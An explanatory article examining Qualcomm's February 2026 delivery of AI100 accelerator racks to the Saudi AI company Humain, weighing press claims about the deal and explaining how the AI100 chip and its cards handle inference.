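# Qualcomm AI100 chips at Humain in Saudi Arabia

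## The two companies and the terms needed to follow the deal

In February 2026 Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, received racks of computing equipment from Qualcomm, the American maker of smartphone chips. The racks contain the AI100, a chip for running trained AI models that Qualcomm unveiled in 2019. The first phase comprises 1,024 accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Ismail (2026) reported this number in *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center*, citing a LinkedIn post by Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin. The first customer is the software company Adobe. In *Qualcomm's 2019-vintage AI100 chip finally scores a major deployment*, a Tom's Hardware news article, Ferreira (2026) found no earlier deployment of Qualcomm's accelerators on this scale.

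### Humain

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain on 12 May 2025 as a company of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It is based in Riyadh. The Public Investment Fund (2025) wanted Humain to streamline the kingdom's existing data-center projects and to buy hardware, among other tasks. The fund's older AI venture, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, moved into Humain the same year, according to Wamda (2025).

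PIF owns 51% of Humain, and the oil company Saudi Aramco owns 49%. Descriptions from before November 2026 give PIF as the owner and are out of date. PIF and Aramco agreed on the outline of the sale in October 2025 and announced its closing on 1 November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Aramco is putting about $2.6 billion in cash into Humain during 2026 and is also contributing its own AI, computing and digital assets, according to Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. The Qualcomm racks arrived about eight months before the purchase closed.

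Amin, a Jordanian-American, was still running the company in September 2026, when Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, described its project as a bet that Saudi Arabia can join the United States and China as an AI superpower. Humain divides its business into data centers, cloud computing, AI models and finished AI products for customers. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists products that include a chat application, a line of computers called Horizon, and Humain One, software for businesses. Humain's main model is ALLaM, a large language model (a program that reads and writes text) made primarily for Arabic. Humain shares credit for ALLaM with SDAIA, the Saudi government's data and AI authority. One version has 34 billion parameters.

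Humain has not yet built most of its planned data centers. The joint press release on the Aramco deal gives a goal of 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. Two months earlier, Hancock (2026) had reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that Humain planned 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. The two 2030 figures may count different things, or the goal may have changed. Both are several times the 467 megawatts that the whole kingdom had in early 2026, according to official Saudi data. Humain is seeking funding beyond PIF to pay for the construction, and Amin wants to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029.

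### Qualcomm

Qualcomm incorporated in California in 1985, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Most people who own a Qualcomm product have it in their phone. Its Snapdragon processors run many Android phones, and it also sells modems, the chips that connect a phone to the network.

Qualcomm's phone chips brought in $5.137 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 September 2026, about half of the company's revenue and 26% less than a year before, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). Apple, long a large buyer of Qualcomm modems, is replacing them with its own. Sales to carmakers are growing fast but are still much smaller, at $1.990 billion for the quarter.

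Data centers are one market where Qualcomm hopes to make up the difference. In February 2026, Qualcomm (2026) reported that it had completed its purchase of Alphawave Semi, a designer of high-speed data links, to speed up its move into that market. By July, Qualcomm (2026) was aiming for $40 billion a year from everything other than phones by fiscal 2029. Its target for data centers alone is $5 billion in fiscal 2027, roughly what phone chips earned in that one weak quarter. In *Insight*, an article for the trade paper DIGITIMES, Li described the AI100 racks as a renewed push into a market where Nvidia and AMD set the standard.

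Humain therefore matters more to Qualcomm than the size of the order suggests. Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, told Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) that Humain was the company's first customer when it began developing its plans and products for data centers. Since the AI100 dates from 2019, Amon presumably meant the newer effort to sell complete data-center systems. Humain depends less on Qualcomm, having announced partnerships with Nvidia and AMD in the same month as its first agreement with Qualcomm.

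### From the first agreement to the delivery

- 13 May 2025. One day after Humain's launch, the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of what they intended to do. The date comes from HUMAIN (2025). They signed it in Riyadh, at an investment forum held during President Trump's visit. In the announcement Qualcomm (2025) promised processors and AI hardware for Humain's data centers, but named no data-center chip and no quantity.
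- 27 October 2025. The companies turned the intention into a deployment plan, which HUMAIN (2025) published on the eve of another Riyadh conference. The hardware Qualcomm named in it was the AI200 and the AI250, its next two data-center accelerators, with installation to start in 2026.
- 19 November 2025. Humain and Adobe (2025) announced a partnership on AI models for the Arab world, and Adobe became Humain's first global data-center customer.
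- 24 February 2026. Ismail reported that the racks had arrived and that installation was under way.

The racks that came in February contained AI100 chips, not the AI200 and AI250 chips in the October plan. The AI200 was not due until the end of 2026 and the AI250 not until 2027, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*. The AI100 is two generations older than the AI250.

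The announcements repeatedly use the phrase "edge-to-cloud hybrid AI". Here, "edge" means the user's device and "cloud" means the data center. In a hybrid arrangement, a laptop or phone handles some requests itself and sends the heavier ones to the data center. Qualcomm has an interest in selling chips for both, and Humain's Horizon Pro laptop already runs ALLaM on a Snapdragon chip.

### Training, inference and the hardware

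A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. ALLaM's 34 billion parameters are essentially its weights. Training sets the weights by feeding an enormous amount of text through the model, measuring how badly it predicted each next piece of text, and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the trained model to get answers, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

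Training and inference make different demands on hardware. Training requires storing the intermediate results of each calculation to work out the adjustments to the model, and training a large model takes thousands of chips in constant communication. Inference needs less memory for the same model, and a small model can run on a single chip. But inference is repeated for every request, so its cost depends heavily on electricity and on how busy the operator keeps the hardware. Qualcomm built the AI100 for inference, and the chip's selling point in 2019 was power efficiency.

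Accounts of the deployment refer to chips, cards, servers and racks. The AI100 chip is a system on chip (SoC), which combines processing cores, some memory and connections on one piece of silicon. A card is a circuit board that carries one or more chips and additional memory. Qualcomm's Standard and Pro cards each have one AI100 chip. The AI100 Ultra, a later card for large language models, has four chips and 128 gigabytes of memory. Cards plug into a server, a computer with an ordinary processor that receives requests and passes the AI work to the cards. Servers slide into a rack, a cabinet that supplies them with power and network connections. EnterpriseAM describes an AI rack as a server cabinet with added specialized hardware for AI work.

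A hypothetical rack of ten servers, each with eight Ultra cards, would contain 80 cards and, at four chips per card, 320 chips. The word "accelerator" can refer to a card or a chip, so with Ultra cards, 1,024 accelerators could mean 1,024 chips or 4,096.

### How a language model answers

Software first splits the user's prompt into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model then processes the whole prompt in one pass. All the tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to all of them. The pass produces a probability for each token that could come next, and the software picks one of those tokens.

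The remaining tokens come more slowly because the chip must generate them one at a time, each depending on those before it. The software adds each new token to the text and runs the model again to get the next, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. On each pass, the chip has to read the weights from memory again, because they far exceed what fits in the small, fast memory on the chip. Some models use only part of their weights for any given token, which shortens the reading but does not remove it. The chip also keeps intermediate results from the earlier text in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with every token.

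Diffusion image generators, the kind Adobe and Humain discussed in November 2025, start from noise and refine the whole picture over a series of passes. The discussion of text generation speed below therefore does not apply to them directly.

### Bandwidth, batch, quantization and TDP

The examples below use the same imaginary chip and model, with round numbers that do not describe the AI100. The model has 10 billion weights of two bytes each, or 20 gigabytes in total.

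Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory per second. A chip that reads 500 gigabytes per second takes 20 ÷ 500 = 0.04 seconds to read the model's 20 gigabytes of weights once. It can therefore generate at most 25 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is.

Arithmetic takes up little of the time needed to generate each token. Each token requires about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 20 billion in all. Chipmakers advertise peak speed in trillions of operations per second, abbreviated TOPS for calculations with whole numbers and TFLOPS for calculations with fractional (floating-point) ones. A chip with a peak of 100 TFLOPS could finish those 20 billion operations in 0.0002 seconds and would then wait for memory during more than 99% of every step. Reading a prompt of 1,000 tokens, however, needs 20 trillion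 operations, which take 0.2 seconds at peak speed, while fetching the weights still takes 0.04 seconds. A chip with a high TOPS figure can therefore be expected to read long prompts quickly, but the figure is a poor guide to how fast the answer appears.

A batch is the set of requests that a chip works on at the same time. With a batch of eight, the chip reads the weights once and uses them to generate the next token of all eight answers. Each user still gets about 25 tokens per second, but the chip produces about 200 in total. On these numbers, the batch could grow to about 200 requests before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights. In practice the limit comes sooner, because each request has its own key-value cache, which takes up memory and also has to be read. Comparing published speeds requires knowing the batch size, since 25 and 200 tokens per second can both be accurate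 figures for the same chip running the same model.

Quantization means storing the weights in fewer bits. An eight-bit whole number can have only 256 values, so to store a weight of 0.3172, the software picks a step size, say 0.01, and records the weight as 32 steps. Converted back, the weight is 0.32, an error of 0.0028, but it takes one byte instead of two. The imaginary model shrinks to 10 gigabytes, and the ceiling for a single user doubles to 50 tokens per second. The weights of the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM would take 68 gigabytes at 16 bits, 34 at eight and 17 at four. The rounding errors can make a model's answers worse, by an amount that depends on the model and the method, so a speed measured on a quantized model should come with a check of its answer quality.

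TDP, or thermal design power, is the heat in watts that a card's cooling must be able to remove. Nearly all the electricity a card uses becomes heat, so TDP is also an estimate of the card's highest sustained power draw. If the imaginary chip sits on a card with a TDP of 100 watts and writes 200 tokens per second, each token takes at most about half a joule. With a single user and 25 tokens per second, the same estimate gives four joules. The card may draw less than its TDP, particularly while it waits for memory, but finding out how much less requires a measurement. TDP also excludes the server's own processor, the fans and the building's cooling. A server with eight such cards running at their TDP therefore draws more than 800 watts.

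## Establishing what was delivered in February 2026

The news of the delivery comes from one LinkedIn post by Tareq Amin, which journalists paraphrased or translated in differing versions. The English account closest to the post is Ismail's, published by the business site Sharikat Mubasher on 24 February. Ismail reports the delivery, the start of installation, the 1,024 accelerators and Adobe's role as first customer, and adds that the project is one of Qualcomm's largest implementations anywhere. Amin thanked the chief executives of Qualcomm and Adobe and expected to have more to report soon. Ismail does not give the number of racks, the card model, the price or the date service will start.

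Three days later, Entarabi's *Humain Launches a New Path for Its Integrated Data Centers* (2026) printed the announcement as direct quotations from Amin. The English seems to have been translated into Arabic and back. In this version Humain hands over its data centers to Qualcomm, whereas in Ismail's Qualcomm delivers racks to Humain. The Arabic word *taslim* can mean either delivering or handing over, which may explain the reversal. The two accounts match on the number of accelerators and on "one of" the largest implementations. In Ismail's version Adobe has already joined, while in Entarabi's it "will be" the first customer. Either wording would fit a customer that had signed up but had not yet run anything on the racks.

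The other articles add little independent confirmation, so five or six articles repeating the number 1,024 are not much better evidence for it than one. Li reported in *Qualcomm ships rack-scale AI systems built on 2019 AI 100 chip* that Qualcomm had begun delivering complete systems of hardware and software, but the article's picture came from Amin's LinkedIn account. Ferreira also cited Amin's announcement.

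### What the press added

The most misleading addition was a figure of 200 megawatts. Middle East AI News reported that the new data center was aiming for this capacity in 2026. EnterpriseAM's *Humain rolls out Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 racks in new data center*, which credits Middle East AI News for the story, put the target and the 1,024 accelerators in one sentence about phase one. The figure comes from the October 2025 plan. The National (2025) reported that Humain was to use 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's rack systems beginning in 2026, with no deadline for reaching the full amount.

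The accelerators delivered in February can be only a tiny part of that plan. Qualcomm rates the four-chip Ultra card at 150 watts, so 1,024 of these cards would draw about 0.15 megawatts, less than a thousandth of the target. Servers and cooling would add to this, but the total would still be far below the target.

The writers marked some of their additions as guesses. Middle East AI News suggested that later phases could use the AI200 and AI250. Ferreira supposed that Adobe might use the accelerators to fill in and generate images. Six months later, Humain described Adobe's workload as data captioning.

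### Chips, cards or servers

Ismail and Entarabi both count "accelerators". Ferreira's article has "1,024 systems" in the headline and "1,024 AI100 chips" in the text. Taken literally, these terms could mean a purchase of only 1,024 chips, or of more than 32,000 if a "system" is a server with eight Ultra cards.

Qualcomm's usage suggests that "accelerator" means a card rather than a chip. When Qualcomm introduced the Ultra card in November 2023, it called it "a programmable AI accelerator". Qualcomm's *G42’s Core42 Launches Compass 2.0* (2024), a press note about a customer in the United Arab Emirates, calls the product "Cloud AI 100 Ultra Inference Accelerators". If Amin used the word as Qualcomm does, Humain bought 1,024 cards. The Standard and Pro cards have one chip each, so for them the card and chip counts are the same.

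The reading of 1,024 individual chips is based on Ferreira's text. It is possible, but the article uses both "chips" and "systems" for the same number, so it is weak evidence for either. If the chips were on Ultra cards, 1,024 of them would make up only 256 cards, or 32 servers with eight cards each. That would be small for one of Qualcomm's largest installations, but it can't be ruled out without figures for the others.

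Only Ferreira's headline supports a count of 1,024 servers. Entarabi's quotation from Amin counts against it, because he refers to "systems powered by AI100 accelerators" and then gives the number of accelerators. The number itself doesn't settle the question, because it is a power of two and divides evenly into servers with four, eight or sixteen cards.

It is also unclear which card Humain received. Middle East AI News describes the Ultra, including its cores and on-chip memory, but does not state that Humain's racks contain it. The article also carries a notice that AI assisted in the writing and editing. Neither the press versions of Amin's post nor Qualcomm's later statements about Humain confirm the card model.

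The evidence for the Ultra is circumstantial. The card is designed for large language models like Humain's ALLaM, it was Qualcomm's most recent AI100 card, and another customer in the region had already chosen it. The delivery was therefore most likely 1,024 Ultra cards, though it is less certain that they were Ultras than that the figure counts cards. A photograph of an open server would probably settle both points, as would a parts list for one rack and the number of racks.

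### From delivery to use

Amin's best-supported claim is that the chips were delivered, even though it comes from the buyer. Amin announced the delivery publicly and thanked Qualcomm's chief executive by name, so Qualcomm could easily have corrected a false claim. A shipping record or a count from Qualcomm would be stronger evidence.

Installation takes longer and ends when the racks have power, cooling and network connections and have passed the operator's tests. In March, Qualcomm's *Building AI inference that scales* (2026) offered some support from the supplier. The article, written for a trade show in Barcelona, mostly presents the AI200 rack, but it also covers a software suite for setting up racks, monitoring them and handling faults, "which HUMAIN is deploying now in data centers". Qualcomm did not mention the AI100 or give a number of accelerators. However, it wrote that deployment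 of AI200 racks would begin later in the year, so Humain was presumably preparing to manage AI100 racks with the suite.

LSEG's *Q2 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2026) is a transcript of Qualcomm's next report to investors, on 29 April, which covered the quarter in which the racks arrived. In their prepared remarks, Cristiano Amon and the finance chief, Akash Palkhiwala, mentioned neither the AI100 nor Humain's racks. Humain came up only because its software, Humain One, runs on Qualcomm's laptop chip. The omission is weak evidence, because 1,024 cards at an assumed price of $10,000 each would have brought in only about a tenth of one percent of Qualcomm's $10.6 billion revenue that quarter.

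A data center enters service when customers can send it work. Good evidence of this would be a price list for the Qualcomm hardware, a public API endpoint, or a record of its availability. Amin provided none of these in his recorded message for Qualcomm's investor day on 24 June. According to Qualcomm's transcript (2026), he said the two companies were "deploying the next generation AI infrastructure" but gave no count or completion date.

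To show actual use, a customer would have to confirm that its work runs on the racks, preferably stating how much. Core42, the Emirati company in Qualcomm's 2024 press note, reported a volume of about 150 billion tokens on its AI platform, Compass, between January and July 2024. That figure does not measure the use of Qualcomm's cards, because Compass also gave access to OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud and Core42 did not break the total down by hardware.

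For Humain, the nearest equivalent is Qualcomm's press note of 31 August, *Adobe Becomes First Global Software Company to Migrate AI Workloads onto HUMAIN* (2026). Despite the headline, the text says that Adobe "will become" the first global software company to move AI workloads to Humain's infrastructure. The companies were therefore still announcing the move six months after Amin had named Adobe as the first customer. They also attributed the computing to "Dragonfly" accelerators, a brand Qualcomm had introduced in June, and did not mention the AI100. The press note is evidence of Adobe's commitment to Humain, but it does not establish that Adobe was using the racks delivered in February.

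### How old the hardware is

Ferreira's label "2019-vintage" is correct for the chip. Qualcomm announced the AI100 in 2019, was shipping it to selected customers by September 2020 and expected commercial products in the first half of 2021. Ferreira also wrote that the AI100 had been available as a drop-in card since mid-2023. That date is too late for the single-chip cards, and Qualcomm didn't introduce the Ultra until November 2023.

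If Humain received Ultra cards, it bought a product that had been on the market for a little over two years, but the chips on the card are still of the older design. Qualcomm advertised "up to four times the performance of the previous generation", which is about what one would expect from putting four chips on a card instead of one. The later launch date therefore does little to rebut Ferreira's point about the age of the technology, although it does make "2019-vintage" a poor description of the card as a product. The launch date also doesn't indicate when the factory made Humain's chips, which could be quite new.

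### Earlier customers

Ferreira called Humain's deployment the first at scale for Qualcomm's accelerators "as far as we could tell", a qualification missing from the headline. Amin made the more modest claim that it was one of the largest implementations, which implies that there are others of comparable size, or at least worth comparing.

Core42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, is the best documented of the earlier customers. One of its executives endorsed the Ultra at the launch in November 2023. Zawya's *G42 selects Qualcomm to boost AI inference performance* covers G42's decision to offer the AI100 through Condor, Core42's cloud platform. In July 2024 Core42 launched Compass 2.0, whose hardware included Ultra cards. Customers could connect their own software to its models through an API. The models included Jais, an Arabic language model, so Core42 was selling much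 the same kind of service that Humain now plans.

Core42 went beyond a trial and had a newer version, Compass 2.3, on the market by October 2024, according to Qualcomm (2024). It has also opened a free service in data centers in the Emirates where developers can try models on Qualcomm's accelerators, and it lists Qualcomm alongside Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Cerebras as a hardware option for its cloud customers. Core42 did not say in its announcements how many cards it had, so it could have had a few dozen or several thousand.

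Others used the chip too. In November 2023, Amazon began renting out servers with eight Standard cards each, under the name DL2q, but it did not publish how many it had installed. Cirrascale, a smaller American cloud company, also rents out AI100 hardware. A research installation in San Diego has eight cards, far too few to challenge Ferreira's claim. Meta's reported evaluation of the AI100 does not count as a deployment. The support that the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced for the Ultra in 2023 doesn't either, since it only meant that customers could order the Ultra in one of the company's servers.

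The claim of a "first major deployment" is therefore unproven. Humain was not the first company to use the AI100 commercially, since Amazon and Core42 had both done so by 2024. It may well be the first to install as many as 1,024, but checking this would require totals from Amazon and Core42. So far, Humain is unusual among the chip's commercial users in having published a total.

Qualcomm has made a similar claim. At the investor day in June, Tony Pialis, the head of its data-center business, introduced Amin as "our first data center customer". Taken literally, this contradicts Qualcomm's announcements about Core42 from two years before, but those describe accelerators and online services, not complete racks. Pialis had joined from Alphawave only about six months earlier and may have meant only the newer business in complete systems, as Amon may have in his similar remark to Asharq Al-Awsat.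 Humain could thus be the first buyer of Qualcomm's AI racks, which is a narrower claim than Ferreira's and fits the known history better.

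## How the AI100 chip is built

An AI100 chip has up to 16 identical processing cores, plus the memory and wiring that supply them with data. Each core is a Hexagon processor, the type that does AI work in Snapdragon phones, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 (AIC100)*. A Qualcomm engineer quoted in WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Qualcomm's Data Center Inference Accelerator* said the company had raised the performance of its mobile cores for the new chip. Frumusanu (2020), in *Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Now Sampling*, reported instead that Qualcomm had designed the architecture from the ground up. Both accounts can be right if Qualcomm put an improved phone core into an otherwise new chip.

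Research on the related phone core helps explain the AI100, because researchers have described that core in more detail than Qualcomm has. For *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, Hao, Wei and colleagues (2025) reverse engineered instructions that Qualcomm keeps secret. Their findings apply only roughly to the AI100, since the two cores are not identical.

### Inside one core

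Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiply-adds, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Each core has a tensor unit used almost entirely for these operations. It performs 8,192 multiply-adds per clock cycle on 8-bit whole numbers, or 4,096 on 16-bit floating-point numbers, according to *Architecture*, a page in Qualcomm's developer documentation.

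The vector unit applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. It can do many more kinds of calculation than the tensor unit, but does only 512 multiply-adds per cycle at 8 bits and 256 at 16. The scalar processor works on single values. It tracks the program's position, calculates memory addresses and issues instructions for the other two units. It can start up to four instructions per cycle, in groups that the compiler (the software that translates a model for the chip) has assembled in advance. Qualcomm said at the 2021 Hot Chips conference that this left more work to the compiler but kept the hardware simple. The company also rated the tensor unit as five times as efficient as the vector unit, according to *Hot Chips 2021 Live Blog* (Cutress, 2021).

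All three units can use the core's 8 MB of scratch memory and its 1 MB cache. Software decides what goes into the scratch memory, while the hardware fills the cache automatically. A separate direct memory access (DMA) circuit copies blocks of data between the scratch memory and the card's main memory, so the computing units can keep working during the transfer.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, often several dozen. In a typical layer, the units divide the work as follows:

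1. The vector unit scales the numbers to a standard range.
2. The tensor unit multiplies them by matrices of weights. This produces three new lists for each token, known as its query, key and value.
3. The tensor unit compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, which gives a relevance score for each pair. The vector unit converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, a calculation called softmax. The tensor unit then mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. Together these operations make up attention.
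4. The tensor unit multiplies the result by several more weight matrices, most of them larger. Between these multiplications, the vector unit applies a simple function to each number.

The scalar processor directs all of this and selects the data the DMA circuit fetches next. *EStream* (2026) describes the same division of labor in Qualcomm's phone chips, where the units can work on different blocks of data at the same time.

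The vector and tensor units can also delay each other. In *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026), which includes measurements of a recent Hexagon phone processor, attention for a 1,024-token input took 2.76 milliseconds. Softmax on the vector unit took 1.87 milliseconds of this, and the matrix arithmetic only 0.28. The exact times would differ on an AI100, but its vector unit is also far slower than its tensor unit, so a high peak speed on the tensor unit doesn't guarantee fast attention.

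### The whole chip and its peak speed

The full chip has 16 cores with 9 MB of memory each, or 144 MB in total. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes it on a 7-nanometer process, according to WikiChip. The cores don't share a large pool of memory, so a core that needs another core's results has to get them over a network on the chip.

The AI100 has three on-chip networks. The compute network links the cores to each other and to the server, the memory network links them to the card's main memory, and the configuration network is used to start up the chip. Qualcomm gives their bandwidth as 186 GB per second. They also support multicast, sending the same data to several cores in one transfer. A small Arm processor loads models into the card's memory and assigns them to cores.

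The AI100's main memory is LPDDR4X, a low-power type common in phones. Each chip has four memory channels with 64 data wires each, and each of the 256 wires carries up to 4.266 billion bits per second. At eight bits per byte, the maximum bandwidth is 256 × 4.266 ÷ 8 = 136.5 GB per second, which Qualcomm usually rounds to 137.

The chip's advertised peak of 400 TOPS counts only the tensor units' operations. Each of the 16 cores can do 8,192 multiply-adds per clock cycle, and each multiply-add counts as two operations, so the chip can do 16 × 8,192 × 2 = 262,144 operations per cycle. WikiChip Fuse inferred from the 400 TOPS figure that the clock runs at about 1.5 billion cycles per second (1.5 GHz). With 16-bit numbers, the cores do half as many operations per cycle, which gives the advertised peak of 200 TFLOPS. Both figures assume that every multiplier does useful work in every cycle.

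The chip can sustain 400 TOPS only if it uses each weight many times per read from memory. The memory delivers 137 GB per second, so the chip can do about 2,900 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. An 8-bit weight occupies one byte and needs two operations per token, so the chip would have to apply each weight to roughly 1,460 tokens to keep its tensor units fully busy.

### The cards

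The Standard and Pro cards each have one chip and differ mainly in their number of active cores and amount of memory. The Ultra has four chips, which connect through a switch for PCIe, the standard connection between a server and its cards. The figures below come from Qualcomm's product page, *Cloud AI 100 Ultra*. Where the developer documentation gives different figures, they are in parentheses.

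| | Standard | Pro | Ultra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI100 chips | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Active cores | 14 | 16 | 64 |
| Peak at 8 bits (TOPS) | 350 (325) | 400 (375) | 870 |
| Peak at 16 bits (TFLOPS) | 175 (110) | 200 (125) | 288 (290) |
| On-chip memory | 126 MB | 144 MB | 576 MB |
| Main memory | 16 GB | 32 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 137 GB/s | 137 GB/s | 548 GB/s |
| TDP | 75 W | 75 W | 150 W |
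| PCIe 4.0 lanes to the server | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Qualcomm does not explain why it publishes two sets of peak performance figures. In the developer documentation, every card's 16-bit peak is about a third of its 8-bit peak, although the tensor unit does half as many 16-bit operations per cycle as 8-bit ones. One possible explanation is that the chips have to run more slowly on 16-bit numbers to stay within their power limit. The higher figures for the Standard and Pro look like theoretical maximums at full clock speed.

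An Ultra card has four times as many chips as a Pro but only 2.2 to 2.3 times its peak 8-bit throughput, probably because its TDP is only twice the Pro's, which leaves at most 37.5 watts for each chip. All 64 cores are active, so the lower throughput per chip must come from a slower clock. The Ultra's 870 TOPS corresponds to about 0.83 GHz, a little over half of the Pro's 1.5 GHz.

Running more chips at a lower speed gets more work from the same power. A slower clock allows a lower voltage, and the energy per operation falls roughly with the square of the voltage. In 2021 Qualcomm reported about 150 TOPS from one chip at 12 watts and 363 TOPS at just under 70, so nearly six times the power gave 2.4 times the speed. The figures come from an image-processing operation in which half of the input values were zeros, which lowers power use, but the pattern holds for chips in general. Each chip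 on an Ultra card reaches 54% to 58% of the Pro's peak 8-bit speed on half the power.

Qualcomm's launch claim of up to four times the performance is plausible for work limited by memory bandwidth, such as generating text, because bandwidth grew fourfold. The claim does not match the card's peak arithmetic speed, which grew by less.

The Ultra's 128 GB of memory and 548 GB per second of memory bandwidth are totals across four chips, each with its own memory. *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* (2025) explains that operators can use each chip on its own or combine them for a larger model. But a chip's eight-lane PCIe link carries only about 16 GB per second in each direction, roughly a ninth of what the chip can read from its own memory. When several chips share a model, each one should therefore keep its part of the weights in its own memory and send the others only intermediate results.

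### One matrix multiplication, from memory to result

Suppose one chip on an Ultra card has to multiply a prompt of 1,024 tokens by a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, sizes typical of a small language model. At 8 bits per weight, the matrix takes up 16.8 MB. The compiler could divide the work differently from the way described below.

The server has already copied the model into the card's LPDDR memory. The compiler has assigned each of the 16 cores 256 columns of the matrix, or about 1 MB of weights. Every core needs the whole input, which is 4.2 MB at one byte per number, and multicast can send it to all of them at once.

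The DMA circuits now copy each core's weights into that core's scratch memory. The cores share the four memory channels, so fetching all 16.8 MB takes at least 122 microseconds, no matter how many cores take part.

In each core, the tensor unit multiplies data in small square blocks called tiles. On the phone chips that Hao and colleagues examined, a tile of 16-bit numbers measures 32 × 32. The matrix unit multiplies a tile of inputs by a tile of weights, adds the result to the running total from earlier pairs, and writes out the total after the last pair. The whole multiplication takes 17.2 billion multiply-adds. At 0.83 GHz, the 16 tensor units need at least about 158 microseconds to do them.

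During those 158 microseconds, the DMA circuits can fetch the weights for the next matrix into a second area of the scratch memory. *Hexagon-MLIR* (Absar, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique, called double buffering, in a compiler that Qualcomm is developing for Hexagon processors. The input, two sets of weights and the results need about 7 of the 8 MB. With good timing, the cores hardly have to wait for memory. The compiler can also combine successive operations so that the vector unit works on the results directly in the scratch memory, without first moving them to the LPDDR and back.

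When the model generates its answer, it processes only one new token per pass. Fetching the same matrix still takes 122 microseconds, but the arithmetic takes only about 0.15 microseconds at the peak rate. The real rate would be lower, because a single token fills only one row of a 32-row tile. *Tandem* (2026) describes how software for the phone chips often gives such work to the vector unit for this reason. The AI100's vector units are much slower, but they could in theory finish the multiplication in about 2.5 microseconds, so even they would be idle nearly all the time while the weights are fetched.

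### Phone memory instead of stacked memory

Most graphics processors (GPUs) for AI data centers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. The short distance allows many more wires. A stack of HBM2, a version from 2016, has 1,024 data wires and delivers 307 GB per second (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Each data wire of the AI100's LPDDR4X memory is faster, but the chip has only 256 of them, so its memory bandwidth is less than half that of one HBM2 stack.

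Nvidia's A100, a GPU with a confusingly similar name, was new when Qualcomm sent out the first AI100 samples in 2020. The A100 has five HBM stacks, and its 40 GB version reads 1,555 GB per second from memory, about 11 times as much as one AI100 chip and nearly three times as much as an Ultra card.

HBM is expensive, however. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) puts the price of a recent version at roughly $15 per gigabyte, about three times that of the memory on ordinary graphics cards, and estimates that HBM makes up 35% to 45% of an accelerator's manufacturing cost. LPDDR capacity is also easier to add because the chips sit on the circuit board. An Ultra card has more than three times the memory of that A100.

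The AI100's memory draws little power mainly because it delivers little data. Despite the "low-power" in its name, LPDDR probably does not need less energy than HBM to deliver the same data. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit for the A100's HBM and 5.0 for LPDDR5X, a newer type than the AI100's. These figures cover only the memory itself, not any long-distance link. At those rates, reading 137 GB per second from LPDDR would take about 5.5 watts, and reading 1,555 GB per second from HBM would take about 57.

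LPDDR has a clear advantage over HBM in capacity per watt. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, current LPDDR5 holds about 5 GB per watt, against 1 for HBM4. HBM4 has more bandwidth, with 41 GB per second per watt against 17 for LPDDR5. Similarly, per watt of TDP, an Ultra holds about five times as much data as a 250-watt A100 but reads only about 60% as much per second.

Qualcomm compensated for the low bandwidth with 144 MB of on-chip memory. Reading data from the scratch memory is quick and takes far less energy than reading it from outside the chip. On the A100, Karfakis and colleagues put the difference between main memory and the small memory inside each core at about a factor of eight. In its 2021 talk, Qualcomm said the 144 MB could keep all of a model's weights on the chip, which was realistic for many models of the time. It had already conceded to Frumusanu that the chip would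 perform differently on work that overflowed this memory. Qualcomm called this a deliberate balance, agreed with customers who had particular workloads in mind.

Language models then grew much faster than on-chip memory. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq had tried to do without external memory, but both had to add it later, according to Ma and Patterson. The AI100 had external memory from the start, so it can run models too large for its on-chip memory, though more slowly than its peak figures suggest. Qualcomm still uses LPDDR in the AI200, which has 768 GB per card, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

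### Which work suits the chip

The AI100 is best suited to image recognition. ResNet-50, a widely used model for classifying images, has about 26 million weights. At 8 bits each, they take up 26 MB and can stay on the chip from one image to the next. The model also applies the same small grid of weights at many positions in an image, so each weight is used many times. Qualcomm used ResNet-50 to advertise the AI100 in 2020, and Frumusanu warned that this test was the most favorable one for the design.

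Some larger models also do well if they process a lot of data in each pass. BERT-large, a language model from 2018, has about 340 million weights, too many for the on-chip memory of a single chip. But it analyzes a text in one pass instead of writing an answer token by token, so it can apply each weight to all the tokens of a batch. Diffusion image generators are similar, and Ma and Patterson count arithmetic, rather than memory, as the main demand these models place on hardware.

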